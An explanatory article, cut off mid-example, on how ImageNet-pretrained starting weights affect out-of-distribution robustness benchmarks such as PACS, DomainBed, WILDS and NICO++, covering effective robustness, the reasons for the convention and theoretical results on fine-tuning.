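# ImageNet-Pretrained Starting Weights in Out-of-Distribution Robustness Experiments

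## Distribution shifts, starting weights and how robustness is measured

An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "guitar". Nearly all image classifiers today are neural networks, and a network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Out-of-distribution robustness is how well a classifier keeps its accuracy on images that differ systematically from its training images. Researchers who measure it rarely start with an untrained network. They usually start with weights from earlier training on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version, ImageNet-1K, has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. They then continue training on the benchmark's own images. The final score therefore depends on both sets of training images, and it can be hard to tell how much each contributed.

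### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and its test data. One example comes from camera traps, which are motion- or heat-triggered cameras that biologists use to monitor wildlife. Each camera is fixed in place, so the background hardly changes between pictures. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest and trained a classifier on pictures from ten of them. It tested the classifier on pictures the same ten cameras took on other days, and on pictures of the same species from nine cameras in the same region that had supplied no training data.

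With empty frames removed, the classifier mislabelled 19.06% of the images from the familiar cameras and 41.04% of those from the new ones. Its in-distribution accuracy (on test images from the training distribution) was therefore about 81%, and its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy was about 59%. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at new locations was still more than double the error at familiar ones. Beery and colleagues thought the overall mix of species was an unlikely cause because it was similar in the two test sets. Their network, an Inception-v3, had started from ImageNet weights, so pretraining did not prevent the drop. Without a run from random weights, it is unclear whether pretraining made the drop smaller.

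*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used a version of these images with four cameras and ten classes. Its ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 averaged 47.2% accuracy on images from cameras not used in training. *WildIng* (2026) pairs the American images with ones from the African savanna to study distribution shift between continents.

Shifts also differ in whether the test images contain anything new. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, call a shift in-support when every test input could reasonably have come from the training distribution, and out-of-support when some could not. In their example of a classifier for cats and dogs, 90% of the training cats are indoors, 90% of the training dogs are outdoors, and the test set reverses these proportions. This shift is in-support because the training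 data already includes some outdoor cats and indoor dogs, but a network that relies on the background will still do badly. A shift from daytime to night photographs is out-of-support. Most natural shifts mix the two kinds, since even a collection of sketches may include a few that look almost photographic.

### The stages of an experiment

A typical experiment consists of pretraining, fine-tuning on the source domains, and then testing on a held-out domain. A domain here is a set of images with a common origin or style, such as cartoons or photos from one camera.

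Pretraining produces the starting weights, also called the initialisation, which are the values the network has before training on the benchmark begins. In supervised pretraining, the network learns to predict class labels, and "ImageNet-1K weights" come from supervised training on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Self-supervised pretraining uses images without labels. MoCo, for instance, trains a network to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image and different features for other images. Researchers often run such methods on the ImageNet images, so a supervised and a self-supervised network can be pretrained on the same images and differ in whether the labels were used.

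Some studies use weights trained on much larger collections than ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-21K is the full ImageNet collection, with more than 21,000 classes. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pairs of images and text, can classify images from a written description of each class without fine-tuning. A result obtained with CLIP or ImageNet-21K weights may not hold for ImageNet-1K weights.

The second stage starts from a network with two parts. The backbone, for example a ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) or a ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer), turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The last layer turns the features into a score for each class. An ImageNet-1K network has 1,000 outputs, so researchers replace its last layer with a new one that has one output for each class in the benchmark. Fine-tuning then continues to train all the weights on the benchmark's images, with small exceptions.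 For example, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz froze the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale features using the statistics of each batch of images, because batches from different domains follow different distributions.

Linear probing takes less compute than fine-tuning because it freezes the whole backbone and trains only the new last layer. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that linear probing relies more than fine-tuning on the pretrained features and less on the benchmark's training images. Comparing scores from the two methods therefore gives a rough indication of how much each source contributes. Training from scratch starts from random weights instead of pretrained ones.

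The standard training method at this stage is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It pools the images of all the training domains and looks for the network *f* that minimises the average loss:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here *xᵢ* is an image, *yᵢ* is its correct label, *n* is the number of images in the pool, and ℓ is a function that grows as the prediction gets worse. ERM treats images from all domains alike. It is the baseline that specialised methods have to beat by taking the domains into account, for example by pushing the features of different domains towards the same statistics.

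The last stage is the test. Most of the benchmarks below come from domain generalisation, a research field in which the network trains on several known domains and is tested on a different one. Its rules are stricter than those of domain adaptation, where unlabelled images from the test domain are available during training. Yu and colleagues observe that the usual formal definition of domain generalisation does not cover pretrained weights. The pretraining data can contain images very similar to the test images, even when researchers keep every test image out of fine-tuning. This is called test-information leakage, a term that also covers any other way knowledge of the test domain reaches the model from outside the benchmark's training data.

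### The benchmark datasets

Six datasets recur throughout this literature. The sizes in the table are those that Yu and colleagues give.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Domains | What changes between domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch | style |
| VLCS | 10,729 | 5 | PASCAL VOC 2007, LabelMe, Caltech, SUN09 | source dataset |
| OfficeHome | 15,588 | 65 | art, clipart, product, real | style |
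| Terra Incognita | 24,788 | 10 | four camera locations | camera location |
| DomainNet | 586,575 | 345 | clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw, real, sketch | style |
| NICO++ | 88,866 | 60 | autumn, rock, dim, grass, outdoor, water | background |

VLCS is the oldest kind of benchmark in the table. All its images are photographs, and the shift comes from differences in how people compiled the four source collections. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, considered such photo-only benchmarks too easy and built PACS as a harder one. When they trained on the other domains instead of the test domain, accuracy fell by an average of 20.2 percentage points on PACS and 10.0 on VLCS. Their cross-domain baseline was an AlexNet, an early convolutional network, fine-tuned from ImageNet weights, so even this first estimate of PACS's difficulty depended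 on pretraining.

OfficeHome contains pictures of everyday objects. *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) introduced the dataset, taking the product pictures from Amazon and the art and real-world pictures from sites such as DeviantArt and Flickr. At least one category has only 15 art images. *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2018) introduced DomainNet and reported about 600,000 images, far more than the other datasets have. The Terra Incognita entry refers to the reduced version with four cameras. NICO++ has more domains than the six in the table, but only those six are public.

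VLCS, Terra Incognita and NICO++ consist entirely of photographs, and each of the other three benchmarks has at least one domain of photographs. ImageNet also consists of photographs, so the distance between the pretraining data and the test data varies a good deal between domains, even within one benchmark.

### Leave-one-domain-out testing

A benchmark with four domains yields four experiments. In each, researchers start from the same pretrained weights, train on three domains and measure accuracy on the fourth, which is different each time. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives an example from PACS, with training on photos, art and cartoons and testing on sketches. Based on the image counts in *Fuse and Attend* (2022), this experiment has 6,062 images available for training and 3,929 for testing.

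The table below lists all four runs. The accuracies are for ERM with a ResNet-50 and supervised ImageNet weights. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured the first set in 2020, and Yu and colleagues measured the second in 2023. The image counts include any images later set aside for validation.

| Hidden domain | Images in the three training domains | Images in the hidden domain | Accuracy, 2020 | Accuracy, 2023 |
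|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 8,321 | 1,670 | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Art painting | 7,943 | 2,048 | 88.1% | 86.1% |
| Cartoon | 7,647 | 2,344 | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| Sketch | 6,062 | 3,929 | 79.1% | 77.1% |
| Average | | | 85.7% | 85.3% |

Papers usually report only the average, which counts each domain equally whatever its size and hides a gap of about 20 points between photos and the weakest domain. The photo run is also the hardest to interpret. Its fine-tuning data contains no natural photographs, but its starting weights were trained on more than a million, so what the network learned from paintings, cartoons and sketches may contribute little to a score near 98%.

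Researchers also have to choose the learning rate and similar settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, whose test suite DomainBed became the common standard, set aside 20% of each training domain for this purpose, and the 2020 column uses that procedure. They also tried choosing settings by accuracy on the test domain, which they call oracle selection and do not consider valid benchmarking. This raised the ERM average on PACS to 87.1%. Competing methods often differ by no more than that increase, so a comparison is fair only if every method uses the same selection rule.

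### Effective robustness

Plain OOD accuracy is an imperfect measure of robustness because a model that is better at everything will also score higher on shifted data. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two models. One falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test set to 75% on the shifted one, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second model has the higher OOD accuracy, but its accuracy dropped by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

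Their remedy, effective robustness, is OOD accuracy above the value that in-distribution accuracy would predict. The prediction comes from a set of baseline models. For many shifts, models trained from scratch fall close to a straight line when researchers plot OOD accuracy against in-distribution accuracy on suitably stretched axes. Taori and colleagues used a logit scale for the stretching; Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative distribution function Φ of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0 on the probit scale, 80% becomes about 0.84, and 90% about 1.28. The recipe is to convert both accuracies of every baseline model in this way, fit a line with slope *a* and intercept *b* by least squares, and convert the line's prediction back into an accuracy:

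predicted OOD accuracy = Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b)

effective robustness = actual OOD accuracy − predicted OOD accuracy

In an invented example, the line fitted to models trained from scratch has slope 0.9 and intercept −0.6. A pretrained model, A, has 80% in-distribution accuracy and 65% OOD accuracy. Its in-distribution accuracy is 0.842 on the probit scale, so the line predicts an OOD value of 0.9 × 0.842 − 0.6 = 0.158, which converts to an accuracy of Φ(0.158) = 56.3%. The effective robustness of A is therefore 65 − 56.3 = 8.7 percentage points. Another model, B, has 90% in-distribution accuracy and 71% OOD accuracy. The line predicts 71.0% for B, so its effective robustness is zero, although it classifies more of the shifted images correctly than A does.

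B is still the better choice for someone who has to deploy one of the two. To address this problem, Taori and colleagues proposed a companion measure, relative robustness, which is the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention causes in a given model. It can be used to identify interventions that raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both test sets.

The measure also depends on a good linear fit. If the baseline models scatter widely, a pretrained model can land above the line by chance, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues restrict themselves to shifts where the linear relationship is strong. The choice of baseline models matters too, since zero only means "no better than these models". Leave-one-domain-out leaderboards like DomainBed's avoid both problems by reporting plain OOD accuracy, but a stronger set of starting weights can raise that score without making the model any more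 robust for its level of accuracy.

### Two uses of ImageNet

ImageNet appears in robustness research in two different roles, and much confusion comes from running them together.

In the PACS experiment above, ImageNet pretraining provides the starting weights for another task. The network first trains on ImageNet, then its 1,000-class last layer is removed and it learns seven new classes. The in-distribution and OOD test images both come from PACS.

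Other studies train a network on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and test it on different images of those same classes. ImageNet-V2 is a new test set whose makers tried to reproduce the original collection procedure. ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of the ImageNet classes. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures, cartoons and other "renditions" of a subset of the classes. Effective robustness grew out of this kind of work, where there are many trained models to fit a line through.

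The meaning of "pretrained" depends on whether ImageNet supplies the starting weights or is the training task. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K counts as pretrained when its weights are used in a PACS experiment. On ImageNet-Sketch, the same network counts as trained from scratch and helps define the line of zero effective robustness. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues studied ImageNet as the training task, they fitted this line to 78 models trained from scratch and compared it with 55 models that had been pretrained on other data, such as a billion Instagram images or CLIP's image-text pairs, before fine-tuning on ImageNet. This comparison measures the effect of additional pretraining on models that are trained on ImageNet either way. It doesn't show whether ImageNet-1K weights themselves make a classifier of cartoons or camera-trap pictures more robust. Testing that requires an experiment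 on those pictures with and without the weights.

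## How ImageNet weights became the default and what reasons are given

### From fixed features to ResNet-50

Domain generalisation researchers used ImageNet-trained networks before they began to fine-tune them. Early methods worked on hand-designed image descriptors such as SIFT. Later ones used DeCAF features, which are fixed features computed with an ImageNet-trained network. In their 2017 PACS paper, Li and colleagues compared such methods with a plain baseline called Deep-All, an AlexNet fine-tuned from ImageNet weights with ERM.

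On VLCS, Deep-All averaged 72.0%, compared with 68.6% for the best earlier method in the comparison and 72.1% for Li and colleagues' own specialised network. On PACS, Deep-All averaged 67.1% and their network 69.2%. An older method called uDICA, which used fixed DeCAF features, averaged 68.0% on PACS, slightly more than Deep-All. Most of its advantage came from the photo domain, where uDICA scored 91.8% and Deep-All 87.7%. Li and colleagues attributed this to the unaltered features already being tuned to recognising photographs. So even the first PACS results included a score that seemed to come more from pretraining than from the training domains.

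Li and colleagues gave no separate argument for starting from ImageNet weights. They justified their dataset by arguing that sketches and some styles of art are too rare for anyone to collect a large training set. Starting from weights trained on photographs is a natural response to that scarcity.

Later papers kept the set-up so they could compare their results with published ones. *Artistic Domain Generalisation Methods are Limited by their Deep Representations* (2019) used AlexNet on PACS to make comparisons "as direct and fair as possible". Its baseline started from ImageNet weights, but its improved models started from the trained baseline's weights, so models that followed the convention did not always start from the same weights. *Batch Normalization Embeddings for Deep Domain Generalization* (2020) still reported AlexNet results because so many published results used that network.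 Its baseline was weaker than its competitors', so it also compared relative gains over each paper's own baseline, which were 6.33% for its method and 4.88% for the next best.

Meanwhile the field was moving to a larger network. In *Domain Generalization with Domain-Specific Aggregation Modules*, D'Innocente and Caputo (2018) tested both AlexNet and ResNet-18 under the PACS protocol. They also applied the protocol to OfficeHome, for which they knew of no earlier domain-generalisation results. Yu and colleagues trace the move from AlexNet to ResNet-18 and then ResNet-50, and attribute the constant use of ImageNet pretraining to researchers' wish to keep results comparable.

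The pretraining data stayed the same through these changes, but the weights changed because each architecture has its own. ERM, the plain baseline, averaged 67.1% on PACS with AlexNet in 2017 and 85.7% with ResNet-50 in 2020. That rise of nearly 19 points is much larger than the margin of about two points by which Li and colleagues' specialised method had beaten ERM. Augmentation and tuning also changed between those dates, so the backbone and its weights explain only part of the rise.

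### The DomainBed protocol

By 2020, papers used different backbones and data splits. They also chose settings in different ways, and some didn't report how. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to run every algorithm under the same conditions. The first release had nine algorithms and seven datasets. Five are the datasets described earlier: PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and DomainNet. The other two, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, contain handwritten digits, and DomainBed trains a small convolutional network on them without ImageNet weights.

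For the five larger datasets the network is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Most earlier work on PACS and VLCS had used ResNet-18, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the bigger network because larger ResNets were known to generalise better. They add a dropout layer in front of the new last layer (dropout switches off random features during training) and fine-tune with the Adam optimiser. Each training image goes through the same augmentation, a set of random changes that make the training data more varied:

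- a crop of random size and shape, resized to 224 × 224 pixels
- a horizontal flip, at random
- random changes of colour
- conversion to greyscale, with a probability of 10%

The code then normalises the colour channels with the means and standard deviations of ImageNet, so the preprocessing also follows the pretraining data.

For every algorithm and test domain, DomainBed draws 20 random combinations of settings, such as a learning rate between 0.00001 and about 0.0003 and a batch size between 8 and about 45. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the entire study three times with new random choices, including the data splits, to tell a better algorithm from a lucky search. They therefore trained 60 networks per algorithm and test domain, or 240 for one algorithm on the four domains of PACS, and 45,900 in the full study.

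The learning-rate search range suits fine-tuning. The default for the pretrained ResNet-50 is 0.00005, a twentieth of the default for the small digit network. A researcher who trained the ResNet-50 from random weights would probably have to widen the range to compare it fairly with the pretrained version.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz considered an algorithm incomplete without a rule for choosing among the 20 combinations, and they tested three such rules. The first chose the combination with the best accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. The second, leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, hid one training domain at a time, averaged the accuracy on the hidden domains, and retrained the best combination on all the training domains. The third, oracle selection, used accuracy on the test domain, which they checked only once per combination, at the end of training, so that it couldn't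 be used to decide when to stop.

No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules. The table gives the 2020 figures. The averages over the five larger datasets are calculated here from the published scores.

| Selection rule | ERM, all seven datasets | Best other algorithm | ERM, five datasets with ImageNet weights | Best other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
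| Held-out images from training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 63.8% | 64.1% (CORAL) |
| Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) | 62.9% | 63.8% (CORAL) |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) | 65.3% | 65.6% (CORAL) |

CORAL and MMD both match features across the training domains. Differences on individual datasets were larger and went in both directions. With settings chosen on held-out images from the training domains, MMD scored 2.1 points higher than ERM on Terra Incognita and 1.8 points lower on DomainNet.

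ERM also beat the best published averages on four datasets, including PACS (85.7%, up from 84.5%) and OfficeHome (67.5%, up from 65.5%). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected four causes: the bigger backbone, strong augmentation, careful tuning and, for Rotated MNIST only, more training data. They didn't test these separately, and they noted that rival methods might improve with the same changes. They didn't list the ImageNet weights, probably because most earlier methods had used them too. But the effect of the bigger backbone is hard to separate from that of pretraining. ResNet-50 is more accurate on ImageNet than ResNet-18, so choosing the bigger network also meant choosing better-trained starting weights.

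More recent papers disagree about whether the 2020 result still holds. Cho, Kim and Kim (2025), in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, report that their optimiser, GENIE, raises ERM's average over the five larger datasets from 63.3% with Adam to 66.9%. The largest gain is on Terra Incognita, from 44.4% to 52.0%. They took the Adam figures from an earlier paper rather than running both optimisers under identical conditions. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, maintain that no algorithm has substantially improved on ERM.

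### Starting weights in WILDS and the NICO challenge

DomainBed uses ImageNet weights for all its datasets except the digit ones. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues), the other widely used collection from 2020, is less uniform in its starting weights. Its ten datasets have shifts that arise in real applications, such as those between hospitals, camera traps or regions in satellite images.

One of them, Camelyon17, consists of 455,954 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. Koh and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, from random weights because earlier work on these images had done the same. The choice of starting weights therefore followed precedent, as it did on PACS, where the precedent was to use ImageNet weights.

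Later papers that use Camelyon17 differ on whether to start from ImageNet weights. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) starts the same DenseNet-121 from ImageNet weights. It also uses ImageNet weights on three other WILDS datasets: iWildCam (camera-trap photos), RxRx1 (microscope images of cells) and FMoW (satellite images). Yu and colleagues' *ODP-Bench* covers the same four datasets and describes supervised ImageNet weights as the WILDS default, which conflicts with Koh and colleagues' baseline for Camelyon17.

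The difference matters because scores on Camelyon17 are unstable. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that networks trained from scratch to 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance level) to 95% on a new one. The variation remained after averaging ten training runs of each model. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation between accuracy on familiar and on new hospitals. Strong augmentation reduced the variation but did not remove it. A gap of several points between two Camelyon17 papers with different starting weights could therefore be due to the weights, the augmentation or chance.

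The 2022 NICO challenge, whose domain-generalisation track used NICO++, is another possible exception. In *Bag of Tricks for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, the winning team, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), report that they trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) and chose a schedule of changing image sizes partly because it suits "models without pre-training". This implies that they started from random weights, but they mention no rule against pretrained ones, so their paper leaves open whether the organisers barred them.

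Chen and colleagues' baseline scored 56.6% on the public test set. Changing the image size every five epochs raised this to 64.3%, and mixing pairs of training images raised it to 76.5%. Further augmentation, larger images, longer training and a vote among several networks brought it to 88.2%. Adding CORAL, one of the specialised algorithms in DomainBed, lowered accuracy by about one point. They measured all these steps on the public test set, so the 88.2% is optimistic. The same system scored 75.7% on the private test set, which was still enough for first place.

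*Multi-layer Representation Learning for Robust OOD Image Classification* (2022) started a ResNet-18 from ImageNet weights and used the older, smaller NICO dataset, which has about 25,000 images.

### Comparability as a reason

Researchers start from ImageNet weights by default mainly because a shared starting point makes results comparable. If two methods start from the same weights, a difference between their scores can't come from better pretraining. Researchers can also compare a new method with years of published results without rerunning the earlier experiments, which helps when evaluating a single algorithm on PACS alone requires training 240 networks.

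Fixing the starting weights works well within a single study such as DomainBed. It works less well across papers, because other sources of variation remain and scores differ even when the backbone and pretraining data are nominally the same. Cho and colleagues report two results for ERM with an ImageNet ResNet-50 and Adam, copied from different earlier papers. One is 85.5% on PACS and 46.1% on Terra Incognita, and the other is 84.2% and 44.4%. These gaps of 1.3 and 1.7 points are larger than any gap between ERM and the best algorithms in DomainBed's averages.

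Comparability is also not a reason to choose ImageNet in particular. Any public set of weights, or random initialisation, would make results just as comparable once enough papers used it. ImageNet does have a large stock of existing results, but each change of backbone has made some of them obsolete. Even when every method has access to the same weights, some may benefit from them more than others. Yu and colleagues worry that a method could score well by making better use of the pretrained features without generalising any better from the training domains.

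### Small datasets

Another argument is that the benchmarks are too small for training from scratch. Yu and colleagues accept this for PACS and VLCS, though they would otherwise regard random weights as the safest choice for a fair evaluation. When sketches are the test domain, PACS has about 6,000 images to train a ResNet-50 with roughly 25 million weights. A network trained from scratch on so few images may do badly because it has not learned to recognise the objects. Its score would then be a poor measure of how well it handles a change of style.

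The argument is much weaker for the larger datasets. DomainNet has more than half a million images, and Camelyon17 has 302,436 in its training set alone. Chen and colleagues' result on NICO++ indicates that fewer than 90,000 images can be enough, given heavy augmentation and long training. Still, DomainBed uses ImageNet weights on DomainNet as it does on PACS. The small size of PACS can explain why the convention began there, but it can't justify using ImageNet weights on every dataset to which the convention has since spread.

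### Cost and speed of training

Pretrained weights are free to download. Yu and colleagues list better accuracy and faster convergence among the reasons researchers use them. A model has converged when further training brings no improvement.

Results from Cho and colleagues show that fine-tuning with Adam can converge early. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 for 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 steps. With Adam, accuracy on VLCS was 77.0% each time, and on PACS it was 84.2%, 86.1% and 84.5%. With plain stochastic gradient descent, accuracy on PACS was still improving, from 69.8% to 75.8%. None of these runs started from random weights, so they don't show how much time pretraining saves.

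The two NICO papers give a rough idea of how much ImageNet weights shorten training. The ResNet-18 that started from ImageNet weights trained for 30 epochs, while the challenge winners trained their networks for 300. Different datasets, networks and goals account for some of this tenfold difference, so it is only an illustration.

Even a smaller ratio would matter under DomainBed's rules. Cho and colleagues report that 5,000 steps with Adam took 5,443 seconds. At that speed, the 240 networks for one algorithm on PACS would take about 15 days if run one after another on the same hardware. If training from scratch needed ten times as many steps, they would take about five months. A university group with only a few graphics cards might not be able to run the experiment.

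Saving computation is a good practical reason to use pretrained weights, but it has no bearing on whether the resulting scores measure robustness. Cho and colleagues doubt that fast convergence is always desirable. They argue that networks learn the most generalisable features late in training, so a network that converges quickly may fit the training domains too closely. They illustrate this with a small simulation on clothing images, which is weak evidence that the same happens with a ResNet-50 on PACS.

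### Likeness to real use

People who build image classifiers for practical use seldom start from random weights. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that testing only networks trained from scratch could leave a large gap between evaluation and deployment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly argue that benchmarks that restrict modern techniques need fewer resources but are less realistic. On this view, a method that helps only networks trained from scratch is of little practical interest, and it is more useful to test what a method adds to a pretrained network.

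This is a strong argument for pretraining, and it also fits Li and colleagues' original motive. Someone who needs to classify rare sketches and has only a few hundred of them has good reason to use a freely available network trained on a million photographs.

The argument that experiments should copy what practitioners do has become a weaker reason to use ImageNet ResNet-50 weights in particular. If that is the aim, the starting weights should change as practice changes, and CLIP or newer models become candidates. A benchmark that keeps the same weights for years gives up some realism so that its results stay comparable.

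The argument is also weaker when the task is artificial. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that the easiest way to classify cartoons in practice would be to collect and label a small set of them. Koh and colleagues consider generalising from cartoons to photos a useful test, but one that does not generally reflect the shifts that arise in practice. If the PACS task is artificial, realistic starting weights make the experiment only slightly more like real use. The argument is stronger for datasets from hospitals and camera traps. Of those two, only the hospital dataset, Camelyon17, has an original baseline that starts from random weights.

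### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The DomainBed set-up was still in use in 2025, when Cho and colleagues followed its protocol in a paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They used an ImageNet ResNet-50 on the same five datasets, trained for 15,000 steps on DomainNet and 5,000 on the others, and selected models on held-out images from the training domains. They copied most of the results for competing algorithms from DomainBed and from a 2023 paper. Sharing a set-up allows this reuse, but it also makes changing the starting weights more work, because they would then have had to rerun every competing algorithm.

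*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) uses Camelyon17 to test a statistical method. It trains its DenseNet-121 from scratch instead of starting from ImageNet weights because the WILDS baseline does. The network reaches 96.6% on held-out images from the training hospitals, but only 78.7% and 67.3% on images from the two new hospitals.

*ODP-Bench*, from October 2025, uses a wider range of starting weights on the domain-generalisation datasets. It studies how to predict a trained model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data, and needed a varied collection of models to do so. It trained a ResNet-50 from supervised, MoCo-v2 and CLIP weights, and a ViT-B/16 from supervised, MoCo-v3 and CLIP weights. Each of these six combinations was trained with five random seeds, giving 30 models per test setting and 120 in total for PACS.

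On the WILDS image datasets, the same team varied the architecture instead. All 30 networks started from supervised ImageNet weights, which the team considered standard for these datasets, even though the benchmark was designed for variety. The team publicly released all 1,444 models in the collection, so other researchers can compare the three kinds of starting weights on PACS or DomainNet without training their own.

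## What theory predicts about the effect of starting weights

Fine-tuning and training from scratch minimise the same loss on the same images and differ only in their starting weights. A ResNet-50 has far more weights than a few thousand images can determine, so many different settings of the weights fit the training images equally well. These settings can still produce different predictions for new images, and the starting weights influence which of them training reaches. If a single setting minimised the loss and training always reached it, the starting weights could change how long training took but not the final classifier.

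Theorists study the effect of starting weights in models small enough for exact proofs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024) used logistic regression to work out which test inputs the starting weights can affect. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) uses a two-layer linear network to show how fine-tuning can distort good pretrained features.

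### Logistic regression: Theorem 4.1

Logistic regression multiplies each number in an input *x* by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total, or score, means the label +1, and a negative one means −1. Training minimises the logistic loss:

L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ · w·xᵢ))

Theorem 4.1 of Cohen-Wang and colleagues rests on two assumptions about the training data. First, the inputs lie in a subspace *W* with fewer dimensions than the whole input space, so some kinds of variation never occur in training. Second, the loss has a minimum. This excludes data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, because larger and larger weights would then keep lowering the loss. Gradient descent with a suitable learning rate then converges to

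final weights = w* + w⊥

Here *w** lies in *W* and depends only on the training data. The other term, *w⊥*, is the component of the starting weights orthogonal to *W*.

The proof relies on the gradient being a linear combination of the training inputs. The gradient therefore lies in *W*, so no update can change the orthogonal component. That component also adds nothing to the score of any training point, so it doesn't affect the loss or how the rest of the weights change. The loss has only one minimum in *W*, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting weights.

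A small example has four training points, all at (1, 0), with three labeled +1 and one labeled −1. The score at (1, 0) is the first weight, *w₁*, so the loss is 3·log(1 + e^(−w₁)) + log(1 + e^(w₁)). The loss is lowest when the model gives the label +1 a probability of 3/4, which happens at w₁ = ln 3, or about 1.10. With the learning rate from the proof, which is 1 here, gradient descent from w₁ = 0 moves to 1.00, 1.08 and 1.09 in its first three steps. The second weight stays at its starting value because the second coordinate of every training point is zero.

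The table compares two starting values for the second weight. The correct label of the new point (0.5, 1) is +1.

| Starting second weight | Final weights | Score at (0.5, 1) | Score at (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | (1.10, −0.8) | −0.25 (wrong) | 2.20 |
| 1.2 | (1.10, 1.2) | 1.75 (right) | 2.20 |

Both models have the same training loss and give the same score to every point on the first axis. Their predictions for (0.5, 1) differ only because their second weights started at different values.

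The theorem shows where starting weights can matter, but it doesn't show that pretrained weights are better. A random start could happen to have the useful value of 1.2, while a pretrained start could have the harmful value of −0.8. Pretraining helps only if the component it leaves outside *W* suits the new inputs, for instance because it produces features that change little between day and night.

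Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude from this result that, as a rule of thumb, pretraining can help a model extrapolate to out-of-support inputs but does not correct biases in the training data. In their example of indoor cats and outdoor dogs, the training images determine how much weight the model gives the background, so training reaches the same value from any starting weights. They tested the rule on real images with CLIP and AugReg weights, not the standard ImageNet-1K weights.

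The rule is looser than the theorem, because a subspace is not the same as the support of a distribution. In the example above, the point (100, 0) looks nothing like the training data, but it lies in the training subspace, so under the theorem it gets the same score from both starts. Conversely, even a new photograph from a familiar domain would usually lie partly outside the training subspace in raw pixels. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and the 6,062 images available for training when sketches are the hidden PACS domain can span at most 6,062 dimensions of that space. The rule makes more sense if the dimensions stand for meaningful features such as lighting or drawing style, but then the theorem supports it only by analogy.

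The exact formula also fails under common training settings. DomainBed uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately. If all the training inputs were multiples of (1, 2), gradient descent would move the weights only along (1, 2), while Adam's first step would be roughly along (1, 1) and would change the orthogonal component. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, slowly shrinks that component towards zero and, with enough training, would erase the influence of the starting weights.

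### How fine-tuning distorts good features

Fine-tuning adds a new last layer, usually with random starting weights, to a trained backbone. Logistic regression has no backbone, so it can't show what happens when the backbone and last layer train together.

Kumar and colleagues model the network's prediction for an input *x* as v·(Bx). The matrix *B* is the backbone, which turns the *d* numbers in the input into *k* features. The vector *v* is the last layer, the only part that linear probing trains. The loss is the squared error, and training takes infinitely small steps.

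The analysis assumes that the pretrained features are good, meaning that *B* starts close to an ideal matrix with which a single last layer could give correct answers on both the training and test distributions. It also assumes a large shift, in which test inputs vary in directions that the training inputs don't cover. An example in the paper has 10,000 input dimensions, of which the training data span 5,000, and 100 features.

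The distortion follows from the gradient. Each training input *x* changes *B* by a multiple of v·xᵀ. If a direction *u* is orthogonal to every training input, xᵀu is zero, so the features *Bu* keep their pretrained values. The features change along directions spanned by the training inputs, and the last layer adapts to those changes. At test time, the same last layer is also applied to the unchanged features.

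An invented example with two input variables and one feature shows how large this effect can be. The correct answer is 3x₁ + 4x₂. The pretrained feature, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, is perfect because multiplying it by 5 always gives the correct answer. The only training example is the input (1, 0), with the answer 3.

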